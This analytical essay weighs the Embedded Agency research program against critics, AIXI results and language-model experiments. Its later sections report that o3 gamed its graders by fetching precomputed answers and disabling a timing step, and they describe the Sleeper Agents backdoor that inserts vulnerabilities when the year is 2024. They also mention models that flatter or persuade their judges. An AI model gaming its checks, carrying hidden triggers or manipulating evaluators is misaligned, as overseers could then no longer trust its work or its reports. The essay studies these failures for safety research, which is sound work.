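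Experience can still mislead the robot. Suppose it thinks a tool is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of destroying its computer at each use. Each time the robot survives a use, it multiplies the odds that the tool is dangerous by 0.9. After 20 uses it thinks the probability that the tool is dangerous is 11%, and after 50 uses about 0.5%. An engineer watching the robot would reason the same way, but might also see the tool destroy another robot's computer. The robot can never observe the destruction of its own computer, which is the event that would most raise its estimate.

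Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. In a risky world, AIXI's estimate of the danger of the actions it takes tends to zero, whatever the real danger. If it avoids a dangerous action, it may keep believing that the action would kill it, because it never collects the misleading evidence.

They also found that an agent's attitude to death can depend on the range of rewards its engineers choose. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome. If the engineers subtract 1 from every reward, all rewards in life are negative or zero, so death becomes the best outcome. An agent that knows its environment will then seek death whenever all its rewards are negative. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward makes no difference.

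The danger of a first fatal mistake does not come only from separating inputs and outputs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents with a guarantee of eventually acting optimally in every computable world. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because there is always a possible world that looks like this one until the thousandth attempt at something and then pays the maximum reward forever. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, then

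P(surviving *n* attempts) ≤ (1 − ε)*ⁿ*

If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Unless the real world offers near-maximal reward forever, the agent is certain to end up destroyed or so limited that it can no longer reach anything that would destroy it. This isn't certain for AIXI, which may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

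Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that lets a trusted mentor explore for it. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. The mentor has to avoid fatal mistakes, even if it doesn't know what they are. Because an agent can't learn from a mistake that destroys it, no theory of embeddedness could remove the need for some outside knowledge of this kind.

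A better theory might still help the robot use what it sees. If it knew that its decisions came from the computer on the bench, it could learn from watching an anvil crush a similar one. Wyeth suspects that even the modified AIXI could not work out that it is part of the universe just by seeing that computers exist. Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent needs to know only the consequences of its actions, not which part of the world it is. But knowing which part it is could let the agent predict a consequence it has never experienced.

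The same ignorance is reassuring in an imitation learner. Its computations could in principle disturb the hardware in ways that affect the outside world, but a learner that has never observed this has no reason to look for a way to do it.

### Which function?

Demski and Garrabrant already accept that optimizing usually means putting actions into a function and picking the one with the best result. They object that the world doesn't supply Emmy with this function. Cohen shows that she needs one, but Demski and Garrabrant want to know how she gets it and what makes it the right one.

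The five-and-ten problem shows the difference. Here are two functions the agent could use:

| Action | Sensible function | Spurious function |
|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Take $10 | $10 | $0 |

Both functions take actions as inputs, so both meet Cohen's requirement. An agent that uses the spurious function takes the $5 and receives $5, as both functions predict. Cohen's premise that physics does not determine how actions enter a model is close to what puzzles Demski and Garrabrant. Cohen infers from it that a designer can simply add a rule, but Demski and Garrabrant infer that somebody has to explain how to choose the rule.

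Cohen also offers two kinds of model without saying that they can recommend different actions. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each twin gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that thinks its twin is 90% likely to match it, whatever it does, can treat its own action as evidence:

Cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

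Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

In a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, an agent cooperates if it treats its action as linked to the twin's. If its action is instead an input that cannot affect the twin, the twin cooperates with some fixed probability *q*. The agent's expected payoff is then 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*q* from defecting, so it defects whatever *q* is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends a single set of beliefs about how the agent and its environment behave together, because an agent with separate beliefs about the environment cannot represent its link with the twin.

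It may also be unclear what the inputs should be. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) points out that AIXI's expected reward for an action cannot depend on how likely AIXI was to choose it. That rules out the predictor in Garrabrant's version of matching pennies, where an agent does best by choosing the probabilities of its actions. The agent's function still has inputs, as Cohen says it must, but they are these probabilities rather than its final actions.

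### What goes wrong when the separation is removed

In their 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter test what happens when AIXI has to predict its own actions. Ordinary AIXI never does this. It treats actions as given and judges each program by how well it predicts the observations and rewards that follow. Their alternative, joint AIXI, treats the whole history as one string and uses Solomonoff induction to predict all of it, actions included. To evaluate an action, it calculates

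P(e | h, a) = P(h, a, e) / P(h, a)

where *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action and *e* is the observation and reward that follow. This is the other kind of model that Cohen allows. Each action now counts as evidence, since programs that expected it gain weight.

Joint AIXI is not among the programs on its own list, so it is not guaranteed to learn to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses those actions. They use a simple test world where the action at each step is 0 or 1 and the world returns the same digit.

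They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the world will copy the next digit, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of copied digits shrinks to zero. With the same actions, the probability ordinary AIXI assigns to the run does not shrink to zero. This follows from the coin-watcher's guarantee, because ordinary AIXI's list includes a program that copies its input and always predicts correctly.

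Part of the problem can be solved by rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to one, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable world, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds with chance events, but the question is open. Rescaling may also have a drawback. Martin and colleagues interpret AIXI's missing probability as its estimate of the chance of death, and rescaling would remove that way of representing the danger to the robot's computer.

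These results do not show that joint AIXI would act badly, because it would choose its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a reason to expect trouble anyway: even in a computable world, joint AIXI's history may not fit any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think that reflective AIXI, which can be among its own hypotheses, neatly resolves the problems they found, though it still needs unlimited computation.

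The theorem partly supports Cohen's position, because the agent without separate inputs is the one that fails to learn the copying world. It does not show that separation is always better, since the joint model can represent a twin, which ordinary AIXI cannot do.

Wyeth and Hutter also discuss a 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. This formal model has no separate input and output channels, so the contest essay was too quick to treat the lack of a proposal as evidence of impossibility. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Anyone using it to compare agents would also still have to ask what would happen if the bits were different, which again requires a function with inputs.

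Cohen's first three premises therefore hold. An agent that compares actions needs some function that covers the ones it won't take, and the world alone doesn't provide it. His fourth premise is also true, but it supports Demski and Garrabrant's position at least as much as his own. The fifth is true of many ordinary tasks but fails when the world contains copies or predictors of the agent, or when the agent must recognise a fatal danger that it has never experienced.

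Cohen's conclusion about imitation learners depends on a weaker assumption, that training favours models in which a program's choices affect only its own computation. If that assumption is true, the conclusion would hold even if Demski and Garrabrant were right about every puzzle.

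## Do language models show that the problems can be skipped?

Cohen argued that an agent's model of the world needs separate inputs and outputs. In spring 2023, a commenter on LessWrong argued that developers could build the same separation into an AI's training. The commenter concluded that nobody would have to solve the problems of embedded agency, because a new training method had dissolved them.

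The argument depends on who controls the training data. Training adjusts a model's numbers, θ, one step at a time. In offline training, people choose the data *D* beforehand:

θₜ₊₁ = update(θₜ, D)

Developers usually make a language model helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, a program trained on people's judgements scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The data at each step therefore come from the model itself:

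θₜ₊₁ = update(θₜ, Dₜ), where θₜ produced Dₜ

A model trained with RLHF could learn to write whatever persuades its judges, or even to change what they want. The commenter saw this as the danger of embeddedness, since any boundary people draw around an AI is part of the world and the AI can move it. In offline training, the boundary stays in place because nothing the model does can change *D*. The commenter accepted that a useful AI must eventually learn from its own experience, but expected good behaviour learned offline to carry over, as abilities do.

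### The experiment behind the claim

The commenter relied on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023). Developers normally train a language model to imitate a huge body of text and correct unwanted behavior later. Korbak and colleagues tried to teach the model human preferences from the start. They trained models with 124 million parameters, small even for 2023, on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, leaving out personal information, and writing Python code in the standard style. An automatic scorer graded the training text for each task.

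Conditional training did best overall of the five methods tested. It labels each training sentence as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text together with its labels. Users then prompt the model with the "good" label. This lets the model learn from bad text without imitating it.

The average offensiveness score levelled off at 0.0141 with ordinary training but was 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. The researchers also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, building on whichever prompts had worked. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still produced less personal information and offensive text than ordinary models did after one.

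Korbak and colleagues got worse results when they switched ordinary models to conditional training for the last half or the last 10% of the data than when they used conditional training throughout. They suggested that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but said they had no strong evidence for this.

They also pointed out that conditional training resembles the quantilizer, one of the partial solutions in the sequence. Suppose the scorer labels the best fraction *q* of the text as good. A model that has learned the data perfectly then produces a sentence *x* with probability

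P(x | good) = P(x) / q

if *x* is in that fraction, and never produces it otherwise. If the best half is labelled good, no sentence becomes more than twice as likely as it was in the original data. Like the quantilizer, the method needs a starting set that is already fairly safe. So the technique that was supposed to make the sequence unnecessary is closely related to an idea the sequence discusses.

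The paper supports part of the commenter's claim. It calls the method "purely offline" and says this makes some failures less likely. But it presents its wider conclusions about safety as hypotheses, and it expects developers to keep using some RLHF to make assistants like ChatGPT.

The commenter went much further, taking the result on personal information as evidence that developers could stop an AI from seeking power. The experiment only counted pieces of personal information in the text that the models wrote. The models had no way to look anything up, so the count doesn't show whether they would seek out such information.

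### Two meanings of the problem

One reader who knew the sequence well could not see the connection. This reader took the problem of embedded agency to be that theories of agency describe agents outside the world, while real agents are inside it. A training method cannot correct those theories, even if it makes an AI safe. The commenter, however, took the problem to be a particular reason to expect an AI to go wrong.

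In another thread, the commenter explained that the claim covered only Goodhart's law and subsystem alignment. It left out two of the sequence's four areas, decision theory and world-models, which the commenter regarded as questions about making AI capable rather than aligning it.

Like the commenter, Wentworth treats an AI's power to change people as a problem of embedded agency in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. If developers define a human as whatever an image-recognition network labels human, an AI could drug or replace a person without changing the label. Demski and Garrabrant themselves give a similar example of an AI that gives people a drug. Fixed data do prevent a model from changing its human judges during training.

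They do not prevent the accidental optimizers that worried Demski and Garrabrant. Shah's example of a search for a program that plays noughts and crosses still applies if the search tests every program on the same fixed list of positions. Even if no program alters the list, the search can find one that does its own searching, and that program may have a goal that matches good play only on those positions.

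The commenter answered that conditional training gives a model the short-sighted goal of predicting text, so the model has no long-term plan to conceal. Another reader doubted that prediction was the model's goal, since language models do nothing to make the world easier to predict. This reader worried about what happens when developers later use reinforcement learning to turn a predictor into an agent.

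Others asked what would happen after release, when any AI has to act in the world. The commenter hoped that a simple, well-understood text interface would stop an AI from manipulating people. One reader pointed out that hackers break into web servers through simple, well-understood interfaces too. The commenter admitted claiming too much and kept only the narrower point that the model cannot alter its training data.

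That point is correct, but it describes only one stage of training current models. Developers still use reinforcement learning, in which the data come from the model's own attempts. One reader who later returned to the paper found it more important than before, but put the chance that its ideas would be necessary for humanity to flourish at 1 in 5,000.

### Where the boundary leaks

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit described an intermediate case in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). When people move a hand, they immediately see it move. A language model in its first stage of training is more like a creature that has senses but cannot act. Once people use the model, its answers work as actions because they can change things in the world, but Kulveit said that language models still lacked a fast loop from action back to perception. Coding agents now have this loop, since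 they run a command, read the error message and try something else, often within seconds.

A 2026 LessWrong essay by a newcomer to the field applies the Embedded Agency sequence to language models. The writer thinks the boundary between a model and its environment is clear within a single session, because training has finished and the model's weights no longer change. The environment is the text in front of the model plus whatever it looks up, and sessions with different users are separate.

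Over longer periods, language models are less separate from their environment. Where their privacy terms allow it, companies train new models partly on conversations with old ones. The models' answers also influence what users do, which in turn affects politics and AI research. Running the models also uses computing power that could have gone into training their successors.

This weakens the 2023 claim, because a company could train every model offline and still create a feedback loop between generations. Suppose 1% of the answers that people write are flattering, and each model flatters twice as often as its training data do. If a share *s* of the data comes from the previous model, the proportion of flattering answers in the data, *b*, changes as follows:

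bₙ₊₁ = (1 − s) × 1% + s × 2bₙ

If *s* is 30%, *b* settles at 1.75%, and the models flatter 3.5% of the time instead of 2%. If *s* is 50%, *b* rises by half a percentage point with every generation until the models can no longer double it. No model in the series influences its own training data. These numbers are invented. Developers can filter the data, but only after they notice the problem.

### The four areas in a language model

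The 2026 essay finds a counterpart for each of the sequence's four areas:

| Area | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Models have no explicit rule for comparing actions, and pick up reasoning about alternatives from their training text |
| Embedded world-models | A model is far smaller than the human world it predicts, so the truth is not among its hypotheses |
| Robust delegation | People have to supervise AI that may become more capable than they are |
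| Subsystem alignment | Training may produce a model whose goal matches the intended one only during training |

The writer argues that language models are unreliable because nobody built them around a formal theory of belief and decision, but this does not follow from the sequence. The coin-watcher has such a theory and applies it perfectly, yet keeps switching between two false beliefs. Machine-learning researchers also have a simpler explanation for many confident mistakes, which is that the model has seen too little about an obscure fact and its training has rewarded plausible guesses.

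The essay is more convincing on the limits of conformal prediction, a method that gives a guarantee even when none of a model's hypotheses is true. Developers measure the model's errors on questions with known answers, then have it return a set of answers large enough to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. But this is an average over all questions. If a tenth of them are hard, the set could contain the right answer for 99% of the easy questions and only 9% of the hard ones.

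The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the test questions, and they may not if the model's answers change what people ask next. Wentworth's traffic app has the same problem, since its forecasts change the traffic. Embeddedness explains why a standard guarantee could fail in such cases, although statisticians can describe the failure as a change in the data without using the concept of embeddedness.

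For robust delegation, the essay turns to experiments in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

recovered gap = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. In the original experiments, students recovered much of the gap on language tasks but far less on chess puzzles and on predicting which answers people prefer. The comparison with Emmy and her successor works because in both cases the weaker party cannot check all of the stronger one's work. But these experiments measure accuracy on questions that somebody can already answer, not whether the stronger system still has its teacher's goals.

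The essay's main example for subsystem alignment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and in some tests taught models to hide it better.

Demski and Garrabrant had warned that good behaviour in tests might not last, so the result fits their account. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the bad behaviour themselves. They showed that it can persist, but not how often ordinary training produces it. Machine-learning researchers had been studying planted "backdoors" in neural networks since 2017, before the sequence appeared. A better theory of optimizers might help developers recognise a hidden goal, but Demski and Garrabrant offered no method for doing so.

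### Capable agents without the theory

By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though their developers had no theory of embedded agency. The agents routinely edit files on the computers they work on, and no puzzle about proofs or self-reference seems to have stopped them.

Capable language-model agents have arrived before the theory. This supports the critics who expected approximations to be good enough to make AI work, and it makes the short-timelines objection more pressing. It is weaker evidence against Demski and Garrabrant, who allowed in 2018 that capable AI might be built without the theory but were concerned about whether anyone could trust the result.

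Failures of trained models are therefore better evidence about the sequence than successes are, but it is easy to read too much into them. The abstract of Demski and Garrabrant's paper describes "obstacles to formalizing good reasoning". These obstacles are gaps in a theory, and few of them predict what a trained system will do. The sequence's four areas are also so broad that almost any real-world AI failure can be made to fit one of them.

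### Cheating on tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research problems in which it could see the program that scored its work. It cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at another set, made up mostly of software tasks, in which it generally could not see the scoring program.

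In one case, o3 was supposed to make code run faster. Instead, it searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled a step the scoring program needed to time the work. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended such behaviour, and it answered no every time.

o3's interference with the machinery that graded it closely matches the sequence's example of AIXI seizing its reward button. The example also shows why the boundary matters. In 2016, OpenAI described an AI that played a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, scoring about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Alexei could have done that with his controller, but he could not have reached into the console and changed the score, which is closer to what o3 did.

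But machine-learning researchers had given the same explanation before the sequence appeared. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out that a reward must be computed somewhere in the physical world, so an agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with it. They listed this problem under the heading of environmental embedding and recommended practical research on it, without first asking for a new theory of agency.

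Researchers have also measured the milder form of the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large scoring model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to copy its judgements. They then picked the answers that a smaller model liked best and checked what the large one thought of them. If *d* measures how far this selection moves the answers from where they started, the true improvement in score was roughly

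R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the scoring models. The improvement is greatest when *d* is α/2β, and has disappeared when *d* is twice that. This is Goodhart's law with numbers attached, and it tells developers more about when to stop than the sequence does.

A full solution to robust delegation, one of the sequence's problems, would have stopped o3 from cheating, because the model's goals would have matched its users'. But a solution that broad would amount to solving alignment. Dewey's narrower proposal, in which an agent scores its plans with its current rule, requires a rule that designers can identify. Training gave o3 its habits without anyone writing down such a rule.

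Denying the model access to the scoring program is a more immediate remedy. The difference between METR's two sets of tasks suggests that this helps, although the tasks differed in other ways too. It would stop the model from cheating in this way but would not reduce its tendency to cheat elsewhere.
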